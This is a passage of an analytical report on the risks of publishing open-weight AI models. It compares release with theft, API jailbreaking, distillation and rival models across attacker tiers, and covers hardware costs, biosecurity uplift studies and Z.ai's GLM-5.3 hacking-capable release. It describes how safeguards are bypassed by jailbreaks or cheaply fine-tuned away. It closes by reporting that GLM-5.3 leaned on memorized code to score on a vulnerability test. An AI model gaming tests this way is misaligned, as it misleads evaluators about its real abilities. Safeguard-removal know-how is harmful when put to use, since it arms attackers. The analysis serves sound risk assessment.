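How well filtering works depends on the subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can durably remove knowledge of whole scientific fields but does little against simpler tendencies, such as offensive language, or against very narrow topics. The details of the method also matter, since one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. It is unclear whether the results carry over to AI models that work with proteins or genomes instead of ordinary language, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data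 Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The developers of one such model, Evo 2, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, but training it on those genomes afterward can improve some of its risky capabilities.

Hacking is especially hard to filter out because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and both need to understand code. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports a rare measurement in which the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising as Moonshot trained it further, even though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

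Moonshot then compared the two versions on an in-house test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software. The version trained without filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the filtered version, meant for release, solved 81%. Kimi K3, the previous model, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19% but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

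These figures probably understate what filtering could do if applied from the start of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with additional training, so the later filtering could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the first day of training. However, people who download K3.1 Pro can train it on security material again, much of which is public.

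Moonshot justifies the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. It aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This argument about marginal risk doesn't account for the monitoring and bans that come with a closed model, so an attacker may get more from a slightly weaker open model than from a stronger closed one.

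### Where publication comes closest to a security failure

Of the four differences, only the number of holders makes publication worse than theft. Public knowledge, defenders' access and the choice of version make it less harmful, though how much less depends on the kind of attack.

In cybersecurity, defenders can use an open model at once, but developers have so far been able to remove only a little hacking skill without also reducing coding ability. In biology, by contrast, filtering can remove much of the dangerous knowledge with little loss of other abilities. If that knowledge stays in, though, giving defenders the model does little to shorten the years that a vaccine may take.

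Publishing a model with carefully filtered biological knowledge is therefore much less harmful than having the unfiltered version stolen. The equivalence is most convincing for an unfiltered model that could help people without expertise make biological weapons. Publication would give far more people access to such a model than a secret theft would, and defenders would have little time to use the warning, so "failing against the weakest attacker" may even understate the harm.

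## Which attackers gain access they could not have got by theft or through an API?

A release adds the access a tier's members have afterward minus the access they would have had anyway. A spy agency might have stolen the weights, and a fraudster might have got the same help through the developer's API. Commey's formula allows for such alternatives, and we can apply its access part to RAND's tiers, one alternative at a time.

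### The gain for each tier

Start with theft as the only alternative. Let tₖ be the chance that an actor in tier k who wants the model manages to steal it within a year. After an unrestricted release, the same actor can certainly have it, so release adds:

gₖ = 1 − tₖ

All the numbers in the table are hypothetical. They match RAND's scale only in that stronger operations succeed more often and weak security helps attackers in every tier.

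| Tier | Chance of theft, strong security | Release adds | Chance of theft, weak security | Release adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| OC2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| OC3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| OC4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| OC5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 1.46 | 3.54 | 2.99 | 2.01 |

Under strong security, open-weight release gives an amateur ten times as much additional access as a top state agency, and the two lowest tiers receive 56% of the total gain. Under weak security, the amateur gains 95 times as much as the agency, and the two lowest tiers receive 82%. Most of the stronger attackers already have access when security is weak, so those who still gain from release are mostly in the lowest tiers.

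The sums count each tier once, although some tiers contain far more attackers than others. If 10,000 amateurs and five top agencies want the model, then under strong security, release gives access to 10,000 amateurs and an average of 0.5 agencies that would not otherwise have had it.

The table also leaves out stolen copies that reach people other than the thief. Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* suggests that activists might steal a model and publish it for ideological reasons. If there were a 4% chance of such a leak within the year, everyone would have at least a 4% chance of access without a release, and the amateur's gain under strong security would drop from 1 to 0.96.

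### Why poor security makes publication look cheap

Attackers' total gain in access from release falls from 3.54 to 2.01 when the developer's security is weak. Publishing then seems to add 43% less access, even though the same people can get the model afterwards. A careless developer could therefore argue that foreign spies probably have the model already, so it may as well be published.

The arithmetic is correct if the developer can only publish the model or leave it on badly protected servers, but the developer can also improve the servers' security. In the table, the expected access across the five tiers is 1.46 for a closed model with strong security, 2.99 for a closed model with weak security and 5 for a published one. Moving from weak to strong security would therefore reduce expected access by 1.53, while publishing the weakly secured model would increase it by 2.01. A fair estimate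 of how much access publication adds should start from the security the developer could reasonably have had.

This reply is limited because security takes time and money, and nobody can yet buy protection that reliably stops OC5. Better security also can't retrieve a copy that a state has already taken. Publication then adds nothing for that state, but it still adds 0.95 for each amateur in the weak-security column.

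### Getting the same help through an API

Amateurs who could never break into a developer's servers can still open an account to use its closed model. If they can get past the model's safeguards, they may not need the weights. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of its 2024 report, describes how users have bypassed safeguards by wording requests so that the model answers when it should refuse ("jailbreaking") and by fine-tuning the model through the API.

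Let mₖ be the chance that an actor in tier k gets the help this way. If theft and API misuse succeed or fail independently, release adds:

gₖ = (1 − tₖ)(1 − mₖ)

The value of m depends on the task. Kapoor and colleagues point out that searching for software vulnerabilities through a closed model is not necessarily misuse, so a developer has to distinguish attackers from people testing their own systems. Requests for help with a biological weapon have fewer innocent explanations. Suppose an amateur has a 60% chance of getting hacking help through the API but only a 5% chance of getting weapons help. If the model can't be stolen, publication raises the chance of getting help by 40 percentage points for hacking and 95 for weapons. The same release can therefore expand access modestly for amateur hackers and greatly for would-be bioterrorists.

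API misuse is not a full substitute for having the weights, because the developer can still screen requests and check the data that customers send for fine-tuning. These figures don't account for that difference. Removing the safeguards from open weights can also be cheap. NTIA cites a 2023 study that removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while keeping the model's performance.

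Open models can also make closed ones easier to misuse. According to the same chapter, researchers found a jailbreak on Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. A release may therefore raise m for other companies' models, which a calculation about one model leaves out.

### Distillation and rival models

Distillation copies much of a model's ability without taking its weights. The copier sends the model many requests, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The imitation is usually weaker than the original, but the copier owns it and can run it without the original developer's monitoring.

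Distilling a model through its API takes money for the requests, accounts that the developer doesn't block, chips, and people who know how to train models. Companies and states have these things and hobbyists mostly don't, so distillation, like theft, reduces the gain from release mainly for strong actors. The two call for different skills, however. An AI company with no hackers might be much better at distillation than at theft, so its RAND tier would understate the access it already has.

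A rival's open model is the only substitute that an amateur can get as easily as a state can. If someone has already published an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards, another release adds almost nothing for any attacker. Which attackers gain access therefore depends heavily on how soon such a rival appears, and the answer can change within months.

With dₖ for distillation and rₖ for rival models, the full calculation is:

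gₖ = (1 − tₖ)(1 − mₖ)(1 − dₖ)(1 − rₖ)

Suppose an amateur has no chance of theft or distillation, a 20% chance of getting the help through the API and a 10% chance of finding an equivalent open model. Release then raises the amateur's chance of access by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A top state agency might have a 90% chance of theft, a 50% chance through the API, an 80% chance by distillation and the same 10% chance of finding an equivalent open model. Release raises the agency's chance by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.009, one eightieth as much.

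Multiplying the chances assumes that the routes fail independently. But a developer that watches its API closely will probably catch both jailbreakers and distillers, so an actor who fails at one is more likely to fail at the other. The formula would then understate what release adds.

### When the people who gain most are poor thieves

The calculation so far counts only access, but actors also differ in how much a model would help them. For some weapons, the actors it would help most are bad at stealing it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0 of its policy on severe AI risks, states this clearly.

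A model reaches the policy's capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.0 recommends only SL2 for such a model. It acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, but it describes the actors who would gain most as "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" at the level of OC3. Exfiltration means getting the weights out of the developer's systems.

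Access to the weights is therefore more worrying when the attacker ranks lower in RAND's order of capability. A leading state is the most able to steal the weights, but it already employs weapons scientists and would learn relatively little from the model. A small group without such scientists would learn much more, and SL2 may be enough to stop it from stealing the weights. Google DeepMind uses this reasoning to justify modest security, but it also counts against publication, which gives the weights to the people modest security keeps out.

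We can add this to the calculation with another hypothetical number. Suppose the model is worth 10 units of help to an actor in OC1, OC2 or OC3 and 1 unit to an actor in OC4 or OC5. Publication makes 10 + 10 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 32 units available. If the model stays closed under strong security, theft makes available:

10 × (0 + 0.01 + 0.05) + 1 × (0.5 + 0.9) = 2 units

Under strong security, the closed model gives attackers 29% of the possible access (1.46 out of 5) but only about 6% of the possible help, because the attackers who get past the security mostly have little use for what they take. Under weak security, theft provides about 12.4 units of help, or 39% of the total, mostly because OC3 attackers get in.

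Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the passage almost unchanged but raises the recommendation to "Security level 2+". This version, published on 17 April 2026, is the newest the company lists. The new level starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, such as background checks, staff dedicated to insider threats and round-the-clock incident response.

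Those attackers roughly match OC3, so Google DeepMind now recommends more protection against OC3 attackers, although it still considers many of the people who would gain most from access to be less capable than that. One good reason for the extra protection is that an insider or a criminal gang could pass the weights on to those people.

Google DeepMind offers the inversion as a judgment, without figures, and it may not always hold. RAND lists well-funded terrorists among the typical OC3 attackers, and some of them might count as "medium resourced". An attacker may also have hacking skill, weapons knowledge or both. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* rates actors separately on technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and how long they can wait. A group with two trained biologists and no hackers therefore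 scores very differently from a group with two hackers and no biologists.

AI might also make weak attackers better at theft. Banerjee considers whether hacking could become so much easier than defence that weak actors could attack AI companies. He thinks this is very unlikely, and adds that states would be the greater worry even then. If it did happen, publishing a model that is good at hacking could help an amateur steal another company's model that is good at biology.

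The inversion doesn't hold for every dangerous capability, because some attackers who gain from a model are also very good at stealing it. In its threshold for cyberattacks, Google DeepMind says well-resourced states might want the model. It still recommends only security level 2+, because defenders can automate their work too and society can adapt.

It recommends SL4 for a model that could fully automate the company's own AI research teams. The main beneficiary of access to such a model is an actor with enough computing power to build much stronger systems, which rules out most amateurs. Securing the weights and not publishing them both matter for this model, and both guard against much the same attackers.

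### What a state gets from the weights

A state that already trains models close to the frontier gains less from another country's weights than it might seem, because it can build something similar and would learn little from them about how to build the next model. Banerjee argues that the weights reveal the model's architecture "but not much else", though he allows for exceptions. For example, if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, a thief might be able to extract trade secrets by questioning the model.

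The training methods can be worth more than any one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat them as a separate asset that needs its own security levels. They report that, for language models tested between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance roughly every eight months. A state that stole these methods could apply them to every model it trained afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, so publishing a model also gives away a little of this asset.

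Banerjee adds that an attacker able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of these secrets too. Theft can therefore be worth more to a top state than publication. A spy inside the company may get the weights, the training code and notes on what failed, while someone who downloads the model gets the weights and whatever the developer chose to explain.

Selling access to a stolen model looks unattractive. Banerjee doubts that a country such as Russia has enough chips to undercut the original developer on price. He imagines other states paying more than $100 million for the weights, but thinks the weights would be worth much less if open models were only a few months behind.

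He sees more value in stealing a model that its developer uses internally but hasn't released, particularly if it speeds up AI research. His example is a model that makes research five times faster, which could let a lagging country overtake its rivals. Publishing an older or weaker model doesn't give a state this advantage. The post is a quick survey of motives with no data, but its main distinction is sound, because a state's gain depends on whether it gets a model better than its own.

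States can also use weights privately. NTIA suggests that fine-tuning an open model for hacking would most help groups that carry out operations often enough to have plenty of training data and places to experiment, which describes state hackers better than amateurs. Open weights let a state fine-tune a model on records of its secret operations, which it would hardly send to a foreign company's API, even if the API would answer its questions.

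Governments below the top tier probably have the most to gain from an open release. A country with a weapons programme but no frontier AI company can't train an equivalent model, and in the table its OC4 operations have only an even chance of stealing one from a well-protected developer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

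### Marginal risk, the main alternative

Many people who study open models would start instead with marginal risk, the added risk measured in Kapoor and colleagues' framework. Marginal risk covers more than the tier calculation because it includes defences and the harm itself. An amateur's access may rise from 0 to 1, but if a web search would have provided the same information, the marginal risk is close to zero.

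Under their method, a comparison of open and closed releases has to examine how well the closed model's safeguards work in practice. Assuming that an API stops every misuser would make open release look worse than it is.

The answer can depend on which other models the released model is compared with. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. Open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same.

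Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss got almost the same ability as users of a closed model behind safeguards, but without the monitoring. The release added little on this test beyond what existing open models offered, but OpenAI still concluded that it could add new biological risk.

Judging risk by attacker tier improves on a single estimate of marginal risk because it requires a separate comparison for each kind of attacker. In both worked examples from Kapoor and colleagues, the risk depends on the attacker's tier. They write that the existing risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities is "heavily influenced by the resources of the attacker". Individuals or online groups typically make fake sexual images. Photo-editing software already allowed this abuse, but it took skill. Once someone publishes an image model adapted to a particular person, people without that skill can make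 the images too. Almost all of the gain goes to the lowest tier of attackers, who would never have broken into an AI company to get the model.

Averaging across tiers can hide this pattern. If a release adds 0.01 for each of four strong tiers and 0.96 for amateurs, the mean gain is 0.2, which is far from the gain for any single tier. A policy based on that mean might defend against the wrong attackers.

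Theft also belongs among the alternatives, but including it makes the odd result about poor security a problem for the whole industry. Google DeepMind allows itself to treat security as adequate if it matches or exceeds that of similar models elsewhere. It also considers the marginal risk of a deployment probably low when equally capable public models have few safeguards. Each allowance is reasonable for one company, but if every company uses them, the least careful developer sets the standard for the others. Google DeepMind recognises this problem and says its recommended security levels will have limited social value unless the whole field applies them.

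Comparing each release only with the one before it creates a similar problem, because it hides the total gain. Suppose ten developers publish models, each scoring two points higher than the last on some dangerous skill. Each developer can truthfully say that its release added only two points, but together the releases added 20. A state whose own model already scored 20 points above the starting level gained nothing, while amateurs gained all 20. To catch this, an analyst has to measure each tier's gain from a fixed starting point.

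*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* acknowledges that analysts often struggle to agree on a shared starting point. It proposes that developers write down which attackers they have in mind before testing a model, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. A developer could also record in advance which rival models, level of security and API safeguards it will compare open release against. This would make it harder to choose a flattering comparison after seeing the results.

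## Can the weakest attackers use a model they can download?

Publishing a model gives an amateur much more new access than it gives a top state agency. But after obtaining the weights, an attacker still has to run the model, perhaps modify it, and use its help to cause harm. RAND's tiers rank attackers only by how well they can obtain guarded weights.

We can extend the earlier calculation to cover all of this. Let gₖ be the access that release adds for an actor in tier k, rₖ the chance that the actor can run the model once they have it, and hₖ the chance that its help then leads to harm. Release adds:

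gₖ × rₖ × hₖ

In the earlier hypothetical table, with strong security, g was 1 for an amateur and 0.1 for a top agency. Suppose the agency can certainly run the model and the amateur has a 5% chance. Release then adds 0.05 of usable access for the amateur and 0.10 for the agency, so the agency now gains more. The amateur gains more only if r, its chance of running the model, is above 10%. The claim that publication mostly arms the weakest attackers therefore depends on whether they can run what they download.

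### Why a poor thief can be a dangerous user

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, by James Zhang, rates attackers on six attributes, each divided into tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into an existing app | Does things the field thought impossible |
| Prior knowledge of the harmful field | None | Intuitive mastery |
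| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 people or more |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources only | Large permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | More than six months |

Attackers are described by six attributes. Infrastructure has four tiers and the other five attributes have five each, which allows 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 different profiles. An attacker needs almost none of these attributes to download a published model. Running it takes some technical skill and money, and using it to harm people may also take specialist knowledge, facilities and patience.

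Some of these attributes also raise an attacker's RAND class, but a doctorate in microbiology doesn't, because it doesn't help anyone copy a file from a guarded server.

Zhang gives two example profiles. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has less than $1,000, can use a university laboratory and has spent months on the plan. The other is a group of five criminals with at least $50,000 and good technical skills, who know little about their targets and want a quick payoff.

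On RAND's scale, the researcher is probably an OC1 attacker and the criminals are somewhere between OC2 and OC3, so the criminals are much more likely to steal a closed model. But if a developer published a model with strong biological knowledge, the researcher would be much closer than the criminals to being able to misuse it, because the researcher already has the training and the laboratory.

The researcher and the criminals would also want different help. Zhang suggests that the researcher already has the knowledge and needs a collaborator for planning and logistics, while the criminals need the model to fill gaps in what they know. A developer would therefore learn little about how much a model could help the researcher by testing whether it can answer textbook questions.

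Zhang's scoring shows how easy it is to confuse being able to use a model with being able to run one. He puts the researcher in the second tier of technical sophistication, for people who can host their own copy of a model. But he describes the researcher as having minimal experience beyond consumer apps, which fits the lowest tier better. People in that tier can download the weights but need another person or a company to run them.

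### What it costs to run a large open model

The largest open models don't fit on a home computer. *GLM-5*, Z.ai's page for this family of models, lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion weights, with about 40 billion active at a time. The active weights change from token to token, so the computer has to keep all 744 billion in fast memory.

At one byte per weight, GLM-5.2 takes up 744 gigabytes. Spheron's *Deploy GLM-5.2 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out AI chips, recommends eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which together hold 1,128 gigabytes. A compressed version with half a byte per weight fits on four H200s and loses 1 to 3% of its quality on coding tests.

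Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes even though Moonshot already stores most of them in compressed form. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a widely used program for running models, suggests running it on eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips or eight comparable AMD chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more, but that advice suits a company serving many customers at once, whereas an attacker may be the only user.

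Amateurs cannot afford to buy the hardware. Featherless, a company that hosts open models, estimated in September 2026 that a machine with eight H200s costs $320,000 to $420,000. GLM-5.2 needs one such machine. Kimi K3 needs two, which cost about $740,000 before electricity, cooling and an engineer's salary. That is 74 times the OC2 budget of $10,000 but within the OC3 budget of $1 million.

Renting is much cheaper. The GLM-5.2 prices below come from Spheron's *GLM-5.3 GPU Cloud* (2026) and date from 27 November. The Kimi K3 price comes from Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) and dates from 12 November. "Spot" chips cost less because the provider can take them back without notice.

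| Model | Rented chips | Price per hour | Price for 720 hours | Hours for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, compressed | 4 H200, spot | $13.40 | $9,648 | 746 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 H200, spot | $26.80 | $19,296 | 373 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 H200, on demand | $38.96 | $28,051 | 257 |
| Kimi K3 | 8 B300, spot | $53.92 | $38,822 | 185 |

Running the compressed GLM-5.2 for a month costs $9,648 (720 hours at the spot price of $13.40), which leaves $352 of the OC2 budget. That margin is too thin to rely on because spot prices move quickly. In late August Spheron charged $2.57 an hour for each H200, which would have made the month $7,402, but by November the price had risen 30%. On demand, the same four chips cost $14,026 a month.

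The price of running Kimi K3 varies even more between sources. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave a market price of $10.85 an hour for each B300 on 28 November, or $62,496 a month for eight. Featherless estimated $35,000 to $50,100 for a month on sixteen H200s. Featherless's and Spheron's figures overlap, which is reassuring because Featherless profits if running a model yourself looks expensive and Spheron profits if it looks affordable.

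But few attackers need to run a model continuously for a month. An OC1 budget of $1,000 buys about 74 hours of the compressed GLM-5.2 or 18 hours of Kimi K3. RAND allots several days to an OC1 operation, so even an amateur could pay for a large part of that time.

Third-party hosts charge even less, because many customers share the same chips. Featherless offers Kimi K3 from $25 a month to people who type their requests, and sells $50 of monthly credit to people who want to connect their own software. It also describes a customer who pays $7,592 a month for a dedicated copy of GLM-5.2, an amount an OC2 operation could afford. Z.ai's own API charges $4.40 per million tokens of GLM-5.3's output, so $50 buys about 11 million tokens, or more than eight million words.

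At these prices, the amateur's chance of running a large open model is surely far above the 10% in the calculation. But someone who uses a host loses some of the freedom that made the download valuable, because the host can refuse requests or close an account, as a closed model's developer can. Unlike that developer, though, the developer of an open model doesn't choose the hosts and can't make them watch for misuse. Featherless advertises that it keeps no logs of prompts or answers, which protects customers with confidential data but also makes abuse harder to notice.

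### Is a download a working attack capability?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, objects that people who fear open weights overlook all this. He wrote the post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* the week Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking skills. Some commentators were warning that an open equivalent would let large numbers of people attack the world's software.

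Lambert replies that release "won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet", though the best attackers would get better tools. He says a working capability requires the weights, tools that let the model act on other systems, and the computing power and software to run it. Release supplies only the weights. He guesses that an open model on the scale of Mythos might have 8 trillion weights and need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at around $10,000 a day. At that price, an OC2 attacker's whole budget would last one day. He asks readers not to treat these numbers as established, but concludes that far fewer people could run such a model than could download it.

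Tse and colleagues accept much of this, even though they want stricter capability thresholds for open models. They write that the largest open models require a lot of computing power and expertise to run and adapt, so well-resourced actors account for most of the added misuse risk at the frontier.

Lambert is right that counting downloads overstates the number of capable attackers, but his cost estimate assumes a model with 8 trillion parameters. GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability led Z.ai to delay publishing its weights, has less than a tenth as many. His cost argument is also weaker for hosted models, because each customer pays for only a small share of the chips.

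Setting up the software is easier than it may sound, though it still takes someone comfortable with running servers. vLLM supported Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, including the functions that let the model call other programs. Spheron estimates that setup on 32 older chips takes about 50 minutes, most of it for the download. Lambert's point about tools remains open, since outsiders don't know how much of Mythos's performance comes from the software around it.

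Zhang's strongest argument is that wealthier attackers can do more with the same weights, even though publication gives everyone equal access to them. He cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models succeeded more often at hacking tasks when they could use more tokens. An attacker with $10,000 can let a model try many more approaches than one with $50 can.

### How skilled teams pass models down

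Tse and colleagues also best answer the objection about expertise. They describe four types of user. Ordinary users don't modify a model themselves but rely on tools and bypasses that others have published. Skilled developers can adapt a model on one machine, while professional teams and well-resourced actors can retrain all of it.

A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the modified version, which ordinary users can then download. Without such help, the safeguards would hold back most ordinary users. Tse and colleagues therefore write that the interaction between the groups "matters more than any tier in isolation".

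An amateur's chance of getting an unrestricted model therefore depends mostly on whether at least one capable team modifies the model and shares the result, rather than on the amateur's own skill. Suppose 50 teams could do this, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Casper and colleagues counted thousands of such derivatives, which suggests that for popular models it is close to certain.

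Tse and colleagues want developers to test what a well-resourced actor could extract from an open model, even if the developers are mainly worried about ordinary users. A determined amateur can easily avoid the released model's refusals, so a test with those refusals in place would measure a version that the amateur doesn't have to use.

An ordinary user can get a version of Kimi K3 that someone more skilled has modified, but it is about as large as the original, so the user still needs rented chips or a host that will run it. Some hosts will refuse modified versions, which gives the public some protection. That protection is weaker against hacking than against other misuse, because the original Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block offensive hacking tasks in government tests and an attacker wouldn't need a modified version.

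Criminals could also host models for other attackers. De Gregorio (2025) notes in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that unskilled criminals can already get ready-made phishing kits and ransomware platforms as a service, and that AI models built for attacks and run on private machines had appeared on darknet forums by early 2025. A group with a few hundred thousand dollars could run a large modified model and sell access to people who could neither modify nor run it. Having to trust criminals with their money and plans would put off some buyers.

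De Gregorio concludes that people with basic technical knowledge can use open models to carry out attacks they couldn't manage otherwise. One of his main pieces of evidence is that the open model DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered over 90% of the questions in a test of offensive hacking knowledge. As he acknowledges, the test was multiple choice. It measured the model's knowledge in 2025, not whether a beginner could use that knowledge to break into a system.

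### From help to harm

In biology, researchers have tested beginners directly, and two studies from early 2026 seem to disagree.

One came from Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. As Zhang summarises it, novices who answered written biosecurity questions with the help of several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were about four times as accurate as a similar group with only ordinary internet search.

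The other was a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They had 153 novices work in a real laboratory and found that AI help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

The most likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. A model can answer a written question for a novice, but in a laboratory the novice still has to carry out the work, notice when something has gone wrong, and fix it. Much of this requires tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down. Zhang cites research on past weapons programmes that found that a lack of tacit knowledge limited even people with good theoretical training.

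Completing a set of tasks is also much harder than answering one question. As an invented example, suppose a project has four steps and AI raises a novice's chance of success at each from 50% to 60%. The chance of completing all four rises from about 6% (0.5⁴) to about 13% (0.6⁴). In two groups of 75 people, that would be roughly five successes against ten, a gap that could easily arise by luck. A trial of this size that finds no significant difference therefore rules out a very large effect, but it could miss a doubling of the success rate, which would still be worrying.

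So the studies are compatible, and together they suggest that models available in mid-2025 helped novices much more with knowledge than with laboratory work. But both studies tested models that are now old. Zhang cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by six months to a year. If that is right, anyone can now download a model about as capable as those the participants used, and perhaps a better one. The laboratory result therefore doesn't establish a limit on how much current models can help a novice.

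The history of bioterrorism also suggests that most attackers fail at the practical work. *Open Questions On Open Weights* bases its median of zero deaths on a list that leaves out people the police caught before they released anything, so the list understates how often such plots fail. But most of these attackers didn't have capable AI, and the essay predicts that AI will make attempts more frequent and more deadly.

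Hacking differs from biology because the model can do much of the practical work itself. In the government tests, Kimi K3 had to be given direction and initial access, but the work required no laboratory or hands-on training. An amateur hacker can therefore probably turn a model's help into harm more easily than an amateur biologist can, at least against badly defended targets.

We can learn little about the graduate researcher in Zhang's example from either biology study, because both recruited novices, who lack the researcher's practical skills. Zhang recommends testing for this kind of attacker with experts, such as doctoral or postdoctoral researchers, and with planning tasks instead of knowledge questions. RAND would probably put the researcher and most of the novices in the same bottom class, but a model that gives a novice little help with lab work might still save the researcher months.

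## What happened when Z.ai published a model with advanced hacking skills?

The figures so far for each tier's gain have been invented. A release in August 2026 came closer to a real test. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, published GLM-5.3, which was about as good at building software attacks as a model Anthropic had withheld from general release that spring.

### A two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It used the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, the further training that follows a model's main training run. Z.ai trained the model in controlled environments to make it better at finding security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. But the model also became much better at writing exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*,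 an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this improvement as unintended.

Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Meanwhile, customers could use it through Z.ai's subscriptions and API, but Z.ai reserved the model's sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The partners named in *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) are two universities and six security firms, all Chinese. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and it offered to scan the code of volunteers who maintain open-source software. eWeek reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as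 a reason for delaying an open release.

Z.ai released the weights around the end of August. It had already acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

Anthropic, by contrast, had announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It gave trusted defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they used the model to find thousands of vulnerabilities. Unlike Z.ai's delay, Anthropic's and OpenAI's restrictions on their most capable hacking models have no planned end date.

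For two weeks before the release, an attacker who wanted GLM-5.3's weights had to break into Z.ai or find someone willing to leak them. After that, even an amateur could download them. The delay gave defenders a head start on the flaws that Z.ai and its partners had found. Any fixes they made in that time stayed useful after the release, although the limits on access no longer were.

### How good the model is at hacking

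In the model card, Z.ai reports its own results on three tests. The first measures how well a model finds known flaws, and the other two measure how well it exploits them.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, 1,507 tasks | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, 41 tasks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
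| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in six hours | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. Its improvement over GLM-5.2 was far larger at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Skill at exploitation matters more to attackers, who need an exploit, than to defenders, who can often fix a flaw without writing one.

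The CyberGym score may overstate how well the model finds new flaws. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate test in which the security research firm Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to identify them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code memorized during training had helped the model. Cutting off internet access, as Z.ai largely did, doesn't prevent this. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the scores.

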